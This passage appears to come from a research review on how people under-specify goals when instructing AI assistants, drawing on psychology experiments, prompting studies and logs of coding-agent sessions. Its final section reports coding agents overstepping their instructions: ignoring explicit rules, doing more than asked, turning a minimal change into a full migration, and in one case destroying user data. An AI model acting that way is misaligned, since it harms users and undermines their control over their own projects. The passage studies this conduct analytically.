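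A third group in the one-try experiment started with four sample objectives, such as the school's reputation. After an adjustment for the samples, these students listed no more objectives than students without help, and they missed more of the objectives on the master list (10.8 against 7.9). Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people, and they point to memory experiments in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. If this carries over to assistants, one that asks "Should the statement focus on your grades, your volunteering or your career plans?" might make the applicant less likely to mention her mother's illness. But the full master list of about thirty items helped people even after the best prompts, so the problem seems to be showing only a few.

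Choosing a business school matters more than most requests to an assistant and probably involves more objectives. These students were also trying to list everything, whereas someone typing a one-line request usually isn't. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a typical instruction leaves out.

### Putting a known goal into words

In a second kind of experiment, researchers tell participants what to convey. Because participants don't have to work out what they want, these experiments can show only what is lost when people put a known goal into words.

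In Keysar and Henly's (2002) *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, 40 speakers read ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", aloud to a partner and tried to convey one assigned meaning by how they spoke. Although they knew that the sentences were ambiguous, they were wrong 46% of the time when they believed the partner had understood. They made the opposite mistake, thinking that they had failed when they had succeeded, in only 12% of cases. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to overhearers who knew the intended meaning, and the overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers were doing. Knowing the meaning therefore does not fully explain the speakers' overconfidence, and Keysar thinks that the effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to notice how unclear they are.

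Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, repeated the test with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers and twelve phrases that each had four possible meanings. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers thought they had done so 70% of the time, and listeners thought 85%. In 61% of cases both partners believed the message had got across, so neither would have had a reason to ask a question, but in about half of these cases both were wrong.

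*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2011) found that people overestimated how well they communicated more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger, perhaps because they stop checking whether someone close to them sees things differently. The same could happen to someone who has used an AI assistant every day for a year, but these experiments did not involve AI assistants.

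The participants could not rephrase or discuss the sentences, and the researchers chose sentences that were hard to convey. Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to one-way messages such as emails, and only tentatively to conversation. A first instruction to an assistant is much like an email, although the user can normally choose her own words. These experiments help explain why a user leaves out a goal that she knows and could state. She may believe that her instruction already conveys it.

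In *Studying the language and structure in non-programmers' solutions to programming problems*, Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) asked non-programmers to describe whole procedures. They showed fourteen Pittsburgh schoolchildren scenes from the video game Pac-Man and asked how they would tell a computer to do what they saw. They used pictures and very little text to avoid influencing the children's wording. In a second study, adults and children described operations on tables of data.

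The descriptions made sense but were far from complete programs. The children mostly wrote rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and described what happened to a group of objects as a whole without explaining how to go through them one by one. When they described adding a new score to a ranked list, few mentioned making room for it. They had just seen the right result, so they probably left such steps out because they thought them obvious, as Grice would predict, or because they had never had to think about them.

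A programming language of the time could not have filled these gaps. A current language model fills most of them without being asked, since any reader can work out that a new entry in a ranked list pushes the others down. But it cannot infer the applicant's word limit from general knowledge.

### Explaining one's own judgments

Once a draft exists, an assistant can ask the user what is wrong with it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are poor at answering questions like this. They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by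 working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker might.

Critics have questioned both the conclusion and the example. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People can accurately say what they are thinking while they do a task, but may have to guess if asked afterwards why they did it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggested that the shoppers looked along the row and tended to favour the pair they had just looked at if it seemed at least as good as the others. In that case, position affected only the order in which they looked, and a shopper who said she had chosen the best quality was correctly reporting how she had decided.

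Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and limited their argument to how people arrive at them. On this view, the applicant can be trusted when she says that a draft doesn't sound like her, but less so when she blames the long sentences. If the assistant then shortens every sentence, she may dislike the next draft just as much. Ericsson and Simon's argument suggests asking her to comment as she reads, before she has to come up with an explanation.

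The stocking experiment can show that people gave a mistaken reason, which is one sign of a tacit standard. It did not uncover a tacit goal, because no shopper wanted a pair for its position on the right. The experiment also casts doubt on the poster study, in which students explained their omissions afterwards. They may have said they thought too narrowly because that seemed a reasonable explanation.

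### Answers that change with the question

The experiments on preference reversals, which Slovic took as evidence that people construct preferences when asked, come closest to testing for unformed goals. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, tested 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between two bets and later put a price on each one separately. One pair offered:

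- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same average winnings, $3.95 for the first (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the second (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that the students started from the amount they could win when naming a price. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

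A reversal shows that two ways of asking gave conflicting answers. The person may have had no settled preference, or may have had one but had trouble expressing it as a price. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't detect unstated goals or unseen requirements, because participants see both bets in full and have nothing to add. An assistant could get a similar conflict if it asked the applicant to score two openings out of ten and then asked which she preferred, and the conflict would be just as hard to interpret.

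Experience can make people more consistent. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would have swapped. Close to half of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. Visitors who traded a lot behaved much like the dealers.

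People who trade often might have been less attached to their possessions to begin with. To rule this out, List gave people trading experience in a 2011 follow-up experiment and found that experience alone could eliminate the effect. This supports Plott's view that people discover their preferences through practice, at least for goods they trade repeatedly.

Consistent choices don't necessarily reflect an existing preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number shown at the start kept influencing people's valuations through repeated rounds of a market. The valuations were orderly, but a different starting number would have produced different valuations that were also orderly.

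It is also unclear whether experience helps people list what they want. The internship experiment with the six requests included 154 students who were still choosing and 141 who had recently chosen. Before any prompt, those still choosing listed 6.55 objectives on average and those who had chosen listed 6.22, which was not a reliable difference. The students in the business-school studies were already attending the schools they had picked, and they still missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. However, these students had been through the decision only once, while List's traders had learned from many similar exchanges.

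## Experiments with people writing instructions for AI

Several groups of researchers have watched people instruct language models. Their results are harder to interpret than those from Bond's lists or Keysar's sentences, because a disappointing answer can come from a poor instruction or from a model that failed to follow a good one. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so it matters which failures a better model would prevent.

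### Trial and error

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people with no expertise in AI to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe by rewriting its *prompt*, the written instructions the model receives. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI has since replaced.

The participants worked by trial and error. Their software let them test a prompt systematically, but nobody used that feature. When a single conversation went wrong, they tended to decide that the instruction didn't work and discard prompts that might have been good. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would. All of them got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted.

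These people mostly faced what Subramonyam and colleagues call the instruction gap, since they knew roughly how the chatbot should behave but not how to word the instructions. A model that handles ordinary wording better would have helped them, but it wouldn't stop anyone from judging a prompt by one conversation.

Beginners can struggle to write prompts even when they are given the goal and the result is checked for them. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning programmers at three institutions write and edit prompts for a model that writes code. The students had trouble even though the problems matched their level and the system automatically checked whether the code was correct. They did not have to decide what the code should do, so unformed goals can't explain their trouble. They may have described the task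 badly, or the model may have misread descriptions that another person would have followed.

### Standards that change during grading

People who build products on language models have to decide what counts as a good answer before they can check for it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine such professionals do this for up to 40 minutes each. The participants judged answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now superseded, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. They chose criteria for good answers, with suggestions from GPT-4, and marked individual answers good or bad. The software selected automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

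Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad answers, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

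The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant thought this meant Nike should not appear in the answer at all. Another wanted Nike to appear without the hash sign. Both got the same automatic check, which only looked for the sign, so it matched one participant's grades and not the other's. A third participant had not decided which reading was right and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

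These changes probably had different causes. Someone who adds a rule against an unexpected mistake may have disliked such mistakes all along but never imagined that a model would make one. The participant who was undecided about hashtags seems not to have formed a preference yet. Those who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have changed their minds about what they wanted, or settled for what GPT-3.5-Turbo could do. They would have had no reason to relax the rule if the model had returned only proper nouns.

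The grades are imperfect evidence of what people wanted. One participant twice marked an answer as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but they may have adopted some of those criteria only when they read them, as people may have done when ticking items on Bond's master lists.

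Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on criteria with more time, since people adapt their criteria to the answers they see and new answers keep arriving. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they grade essays. Their guess is reasonable, but a 40-minute session can't confirm it. The participants were also mostly grading a task the researchers had chosen, in which they had little at stake. They might have started with firmer standards for their own products.

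### How much training helps

If people leave things out because they lack practice, training should help. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. Each participant saw examples of a finished application and wrote a prompt meant to make a model reproduce it. Some applications were games, such as a customised Connect 4, and others were chatbots, such as a travel adviser that starts every reply with a short summary. The researchers chose or added features that a model would not supply by default.

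Half the participants spent 40 minutes learning to write requirements. They described a Tetris game and an email proofreader, and a tutoring chatbot drew their attention to whatever they had missed or got wrong. If someone forgot the title above the Tetris board, for example, the chatbot might ask what was on top of the board. If someone swapped the rows and columns, the system could show them a game with the wrong board. The other half watched a 20-minute video on writing prompts and then practised on the same two applications with ChatGPT.

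Everyone wrote prompts for two applications before the training and for two different ones afterwards. The score was the average of the percentage of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the desired features that appeared in the model's output.

| | Trained to write requirements | Standard video and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
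| Gain, with outputs from GPT-4o | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Gain, with outputs from o3-mini | 23 points | 2 points |

With GPT-4o, the trained group's prompts improved by 25.4 points and the outputs by 12.7. The number of requirements each person left out fell from 5.6 to 3.2, while the number they stated wrongly or ambiguously rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Participants who left out more requirements tended to get worse outputs (a correlation of −0.49), whereas the number of misstated requirements had almost no correlation with output quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues infer that models are better at correcting mistakes than at filling gaps, although there were so few mistakes that their effect would have been hard to detect.

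This is the best evidence that the gap between instructions and goals comes partly from a lack of skill. Training also changed what people did after seeing a result. When participants could revise their chatbot prompts, only two of the fifteen in the standard group changed a requirement, while eight made superficial edits and five changed nothing. In the trained group, eight made meaningful changes to their requirements, most of them at least partly right.

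Some of the improvement may have come from extra effort, since the trained participants spent longer on the test (19 minutes versus 14) and wrote longer prompts (796 characters versus 458). The training may also have worked partly as a longer version of the warning Bond gave the internship students. And it relied on a tutor with a complete list of the right answers, which the applicant writing her personal statement doesn't have.

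Even after training, the average score was only 41% and the best was 63%. The requirements could be stated, since experts in a pilot study had captured all of them. But the novices had to notice each feature in the examples before they could write it down, and the score doesn't distinguish between failures at these two steps. Many never considered what happened when a game of Connect 4 ended in a tie, for instance, so they left out the message that should then appear. Others may have noticed a feature but not thought it worth mentioning. The experiment didn't test unformed goals, because the application already existed.

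Ma and colleagues also tested whether software could supply the missing requirements. They ran everyone's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts, and it added about one missing requirement for every two participants. This raised the standard group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below the trained group's. The tool would add a message for a tied game, which many games have, but it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells in 51 opportunities. It also made some prompts worse. When two participants asked for something "interactive", it changed their prompts to request a web application, which was harder to build and mostly failed.

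Training still helped with the more capable o3-mini. Its outputs scored 9.7 points higher than GPT-4o's on the same prompts, and the trained group's advantage grew. Both models are now outdated, and current ones probably infer more of the common features correctly. But no model can infer that this game crosses out the winning cells unless the prompt or context indicates it.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

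In the largest of these experiments, the participants had all the relevant facts in writing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to imagine being the patient. Most participants did two of the ten scenarios, which included a severe headache, gallstones and a common cold. They had to choose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers.

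The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to each model. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
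|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. Fewer than 34.5% of those using a model named a relevant condition, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

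Participants therefore lost information at two points. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

The scenario gave these people the symptoms, but it also included details about the patient's habits and medical history that had no bearing on the problem, so they had to judge what to pass on. Someone who doesn't know that a very sudden headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain has no reason to mention how suddenly it began. This is an unseen requirement. Asking the person to be more thorough might not bring out this detail, but asking "Did it come on suddenly?" would. Another participant might leave out the same detail to save typing. One seems to have withheld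 information to test whether the model's suggestions were correct. The transcripts mostly don't show why people left things out.

The models caused some of the trouble too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Some participants also asked narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. So the information participants left out doesn't fully explain the drop from the first column of the table to the second.

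Even when a model named the right condition, participants often failed to use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than the models at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. A fuller opening message would help only if it also made the models' suggestions more accurate or easier to judge. Participants who searched the web may have had an advantage, because a page about headaches typically lists the warning signs, and a reader can recognise a symptom she would not have thought to report.

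Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for them also didn't match those that were hard for people. This is a reason for caution about any test in which a language model stands in for the user, since the model may pass on details that a real person would leave out.

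The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether people will get better results with them. A model that asks about warning signs, as a doctor would, should bring out some of the symptoms that users leave out. The participants were also playing patients from written descriptions. Real patients may describe their own symptoms more carefully, but they have to find the words themselves.

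### Writing for an AI and for a colleague

People can say much more about a task when they think the reader needs it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to plan a project that would take a few months. Each participant spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI, in varying order, and discussed the differences in an interview. The researchers told them to imagine a competent AI that used the latest models, then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

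The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Participants mostly told the colleague why the project mattered and what it should achieve. For the AI, all of them specified the outputs in detail, and half listed the sources it should use. One man planning a home renovation told the AI to consult the city's planning department. He saw no need to tell a human expert to do this, because he would only have hired one who already knew to.

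As Grice would predict, participants spelled out more for the AI because they expected it to fill in less. A software engineer worried that if he told it to use a database without saying which kind, it would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. But participants also kept the human version short to save their colleague's time, so the difference in length reflects both that concern and what they thought a person could infer.

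Nobody ran these specifications, so the study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs to be told, but not whether the extra 171 words would have improved the work. Participants felt that both versions were complete, but most of Bond's students also felt that their lists were complete when asked only to review them. Petridis and colleagues also acknowledge that later models may need fewer of these instructions.

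Many instructions to the AI were about when to stop and check. A researcher planning a literature review told it to get her approval of the search criteria before searching. Another participant asked for a daily report on what the AI had learned and whether its thinking had changed. Such instructions let people postpone decisions they can't yet make, or catch misunderstandings they can't foresee. A longer list of details wouldn't solve either problem. One participant said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start, and several wanted the AI to question them and challenge flawed assumptions before starting work.

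Participants in this study chose their own projects, so they were more like people with real goals than Ma's participants were. The study also had no answer key, so when a specification left something out, the researchers could not tell whether its author had forgotten it, thought it obvious or not yet decided.

### Declared intentions and later requests

A final experiment compared what people said they wanted from a conversation with what they then asked. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) followed computer science students through a four-month project to build a web application. They analysed the behaviour of 64 of the 93 students who started. The students used a chatbot running on GPT-4, since superseded. Before each conversation, they had to declare an intention. They could pick one from a list, such as generating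 code, debugging or asking about a programming language, or write their own.

Some students received extra help from the chatbot, and a control group did not. The researchers read 45 conversations from each group and decided which intention best fitted each prompt. In the control group, 16 of the 45 conversations (35.56%) had more than half of their prompts not matching the declared intention, and 62.22% had at least one such prompt. Conversations in this group averaged only about three prompts, so two mismatched prompts were often enough to make a majority.

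Wittig and colleagues suggest that developers early in their careers may struggle to decide in advance what they want from a model. That is possible, but students declared a type of activity, not a goal. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what a line of the code means has moved from "generating code" to "asking about a programming language", yet may have wanted a working login page throughout. Students also could not change their declared intention during a conversation. They were supposed to start a new conversation, but that meant losing everything they had already told the chatbot.

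The opening prompts are better evidence, because the chatbot had not yet said anything that could change a student's mind. In the control group, 26.67% of conversations began with a prompt that didn't match the intention the student had just declared. These students may have been unsure what they wanted, chosen carelessly from the list, or understood its categories differently from the researchers. The design can't distinguish these explanations from each other or from a real change of goal later in the conversation.

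Across all three groups, students strayed much less from their declared intention when they had come to fix a bug. Only 10.81% of debugging conversations were mostly off that intention, compared with 46.15% of those meant for generating code. A bug gives a student a definite problem and an obvious sign of success, while a request for code can raise new questions. Prompts about bugs may also be easier to recognise.

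Holding people to their first declaration may also make the AI's answers less helpful. For one group, the system gave GPT-4 the declared intention as background for the whole conversation. These students rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 in the control group. Wittig and colleagues suspect that mismatched intentions led to worse answers, although few students completed the later surveys, and only 13 completed the last one.

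## What records of real use show

Most people in these experiments worked on tasks that researchers had set, and all of them knew they were in a study. Logs of ordinary use cover far more people, who are pursuing their own goals. But a log contains only what the user typed and what the assistant did, so researchers have to infer what the user wanted.

### General conversations

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. The model Claude Sonnet 4 checked each conversation for eleven user behaviours. In 51.1% of conversations, the user clarified the goal before asking for help. In 85.7%, the user built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Users gave details less often, specifying the tone they wanted in 22.7% of conversations and the audience in 17.6%.

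These figures don't necessarily mean that half of users don't state a goal or that nearly all have to revise their requests. Many requests, such as a question about how to boil an egg, don't need a stated goal. A user can also state a goal without stating it completely. The applicant's one-line request might well count as clarifying her goal, since it says what the draft is for, even though it omits the word limit and everything about her.

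The 85.7% also describes only people who continued after the first answer, because Anthropic left out conversations without several exchanges. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two older public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, more than 60% and 67% of conversations, respectively, consist of one request and one answer. Presumably some of those users got what they wanted straight away and others gave up.

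Anthropic's figures imply that users went on to iterate in about 91% of conversations where they clarified their goal, compared with about 80% of the rest. If people iterated mainly because they had no clear goal, we would expect the opposite. Harder tasks may explain the difference, since they give people reasons both to explain more and to revise more.

About one conversation in eight (12.3%) produced a document, code or another finished output. Users behaved differently in these:

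| What the user did | Conversations with an output | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal first | 64% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of a good result | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Iterated and refined | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Noticed that the AI might lack context | 15.8% | 21% |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

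People who ask for a piece of work evidently say more about what they want, but they are less likely to notice when the assistant lacks something it needs. Anthropic suggests that users may take polished results to be finished, which would fit Subramonyam's worry that people settle on the first solution they see. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in these tasks, or that users check the results elsewhere, for example by running the code. The conversations can't show which explanation is right. They all come from one assistant, whose users were probably early adopters comfortable with AI.

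In an older study, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The model classified more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked an important fact and would be difficult to answer well without it. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and that they didn't know why.

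The first person could probably have said how long they needed to park and what they were willing to pay. The second could have described the friendship but not the friend's reason, which was the most important fact. The 23% therefore includes both users who could have said more and users who could not. It also depends on the assistants of the time, since users can leave more unsaid when an assistant knows their location or remembers earlier conversations. Many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, and Herlihy and colleagues suspected that beginners would leave out more.

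### Objections to coding agents

The most detailed records come from programming, because some developers publish their conversations with an assistant alongside their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions with *coding agents*, assistants that edit files and run commands on their own. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects.

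Users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response to it. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. These three figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions. Frequent pushback did not usually mean that the session failed. A model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50.

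To measure pushback, Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label each message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something didn't work, or none of these. A message counted as a correction if the user pointed out a mistake, supplied missing context or changed the requirements, so an agent's error and a user's change of mind could get the same label. But the labelling instructions list "change the button color to blue" as an example of routine work, although a user might send that message on realising that the green button looks wrong. On a test set of 100 messages labelled by people, the model correctly classified 79% as pushback or not.

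Three examples from records of real use show how much the causes of users' follow-up messages can differ. One user asked the agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and sent the same request again, word for word. Another user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used. The third, who seems to be the only one who changed the goal, asked the agent to hide a command and later decided to remove it instead.

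Some agents can present a written plan before changing any code. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of users' interruptions. Some of these users may have discovered what they didn't want by reading the plan, which would then have served the same purpose as the prototypes Brooks recommended but taken less work to produce. Others may have clearly asked for what they wanted and seen from the plan that the agent had misunderstood.

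Baumann and colleagues also had a model, GPT-5.4, sort the user in each session into one of three main types:

- *expert nitpickers*, who correct details while keeping the same goal;
- *vague requesters*, who give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent;
- *mind changers*, who redirect the goal partway through.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type of developer. Few developers replaced their main goal during a session. These "mind changers" appeared in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept, and in 8.0% of the others.

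This is weaker evidence about the smaller goals within a task. Kim's imagined user, who rejected three drafts of an essay before finding the right tone, would probably count as an expert nitpicker because the goal was an essay throughout. Each session also gets a single label for its dominant pattern, which may not reflect one change of mind. The vague requesters include people who mostly send short commands or pick from options, and someone who types "the second one" may know exactly what they want. The model's label matched the human one in 69% of test sessions.

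Individual users also varied from session to session. On average, about three quarters of a user's sessions fit that user's most common type. The same developer can be exacting about one task and vague about another, perhaps because the second task matters less or is less familiar.

The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. The data include no private company code. The tool saves a session only when the developer saves some of the work, so the data also omit sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, including any who gave up because they couldn't explain what they wanted.

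### Requirements that arrive later

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages that developers sent to an assistant inside a code editor. The messages came from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A model, GPT-5 mini, labelled what the developer was doing in each message, and could give a message several labels. Only 5.86% of messages asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. In 7.21% of messages, the developer redirected the assistant because the code ran but wasn't what the developer had meant.

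Tang and colleagues call this "progressive specification", because developers describe the task over several messages instead of completely at the start. The percentages fit that description, but they would also fit a developer who had a complete plan and revealed it one step at a time. A feature needs one request to create it and may need many later adjustments, so requests for changes will outnumber requests for new features in almost any project. Most sessions were also short, with 58% containing three messages or fewer.

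Some later requests could not have been in the first instruction. For example, one developer had just added a field for course names to one part of a program and asked the assistant to update another part to match, which would have made no sense before the field existed. Another developer wanted to go back to a software library that the project had used before, which looks more like a change of mind. A third asked why the assistant wasn't following instructions it already had in a file of preferences.

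Developers did make some effort to specify things early. Their opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, against 499 for later ones, and more often contained background information and rules for the assistant. On 400 messages that two researchers had labelled, the model found 85% of the researchers' labels, and 77% of its own labels were correct, averaged across the categories.

These sessions come from 899 developers who used SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations in the project folder, and then made the folder public. Two thirds of the projects had only one contributor. Someone working alone can decide things along the way that a team would have to agree on beforehand, so these developers may specify less at the start than people in companies do. The records also omit clicks to accept or reject a change, which is how some users express what they want.

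Liu and colleagues reported that 56% of opening instructions were incomplete. The figure comes from people who read 100 whole sessions from SWE-chat, since labels for single messages can't show whether the first instruction was complete. An instruction counted as incomplete if important requirements about the task's scope or how to do, check or deliver it appeared only later. The sessions averaged 17 user messages, so users had many chances to add requirements. Shorter sessions may contain fewer omissions. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

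For the incomplete instructions, the readers set aside messages such as "continue" and judged whether the agent could have inferred each remaining requirement before the user stated it. They judged that it could have inferred 52% of them by using everything that had happened up to that point, including test results and error messages. Even an agent that had read every file in the project would therefore have been unable to infer some of these at the start.

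The other 48% are the requirements for which a question to the user might have helped, provided that the user knew the answer by then. (The tests in the next section, including Liu's own benchmark, TiGanEval, fix in advance what the user knows.)

### Clear instructions that agents did not follow

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of coding sessions. It covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier collection of SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory. Several of these findings are therefore based partly on the same sessions, so the studies only partly confirm one another.

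The researchers, several of whom also worked on *Programming by Chat*, looked for breakdowns, meaning failures that led the developer to object or to correct the agent. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 breakdowns and, in a second check, kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then assigned each breakdown one or two causes. The table separates editor sessions from command-line sessions, in which developers typically hand over larger tasks and supervise less closely.

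| Cause | All breakdowns | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cause could not be determined | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Instruction was underspecified, ambiguous or inconsistent | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
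| Agent lost track of earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Agent put its usual practice above an explicit instruction | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

Failures to follow a clear instruction caused more than twice as many breakdowns as underspecified instructions did. Excluding breakdowns with an undetermined cause raises the share caused by underspecified instructions to only about 21%. Many of the developers had said exactly what they wanted. Some had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation or to reuse an existing to-do list. One asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration, a much larger database change.

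These people had already said what they wanted, so better questions would not have helped them. This is strong evidence that, among developers who publish their sessions, visible trouble with coding agents does not come mainly from being unable to state goals.

The result is compatible with Liu's 56% because the two studies count different things. If a developer leaves out a requirement and calmly supplies it in the next message, the first instruction was incomplete but there was no breakdown. A session with a complete instruction can still contain many breakdowns if the agent keeps breaking the same rule.

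The 15.36% probably understates how often missing information leads to a worse result. The count includes a breakdown only if the developer objects in writing. A developer who receives working code she would not have chosen may keep it or fix it by hand. The owner of the checkout that charged customers twice would not object until customers complained. A broken explicit rule is also easier to prove from a log than harm from missing information, because the rule is written down.

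Underspecified instructions account for a larger share of the breakdowns in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. These breakdowns made up 26.95% of the total, and the model attributed 44.10% of them to an underspecified request. In one case, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The developer probably had numbered pages or a "next" button in mind and thought the word made that obvious. This looks like an unstated goal that a single question would have revealed.

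The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. Two researchers who labelled 100 breakdowns gave the same causes for 65% of them, and GPT-5.4 matched the answers they settled on for 72%. The category for failing to follow a clear instruction is also a catch-all for cases where no more specific explanation fits.

The category of failures to follow a clear instruction may include some cases where nobody had stated the rule. In one of the study's examples, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user data. GPT-5.4 classified this as a failure to follow a clear instruction, but wrote that the constraint "should have been inferred" once the loss was visible. Before the first loss, the developer may never have thought to say that user data should be kept. Errors like this could change the percentages considerably, but they would have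 to be mostly in one direction to make underspecified instructions the largest category.

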